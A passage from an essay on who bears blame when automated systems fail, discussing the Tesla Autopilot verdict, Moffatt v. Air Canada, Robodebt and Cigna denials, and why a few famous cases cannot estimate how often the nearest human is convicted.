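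Both drivers had been distracted by their phones, but the Arizona court could only decide whether to convict Vasquez. The Florida jury could divide responsibility, and it heard evidence about how Tesla had designed and marketed Autopilot. Its verdict is one reason to be careful with the prediction that juries will be lenient toward the machine. The jurors assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as Tesla, as Awad and colleagues' experiment would suggest, but they still imposed a very large penalty on the company.

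Holding the deployer responsible can be simpler when no human signed off on the decision. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about bereavement fares. No employee had approved the answer, so the airline had nobody else to blame, and it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

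### How much a few famous cases can show

Like Elish's two accidents, these cases are not a random sample. Journalists and courts documented them because the harm was dramatic, the organisation was famous or somebody leaked the details. Only the Cigna doctors and the lawyers were clearly signers. Vasquez was supervising a machine, Robodebt had removed most of the people from the process, and the public does not know who approved the strike on Minab.

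Five cases, even if drawn at random, would be too few to estimate precisely how often the nearest human is convicted. If one of the five ended in such a conviction, the true share could be anything from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent.

A better estimate would need a register of failures, including those involving no one famous, that recorded who could review each decision, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences. The register would also need to include mistakes that never became cases. A patient who paid a bill that Cigna should have covered and never appealed appears in no court record, and nobody has ever asked the doctor who signed the denial to explain it.
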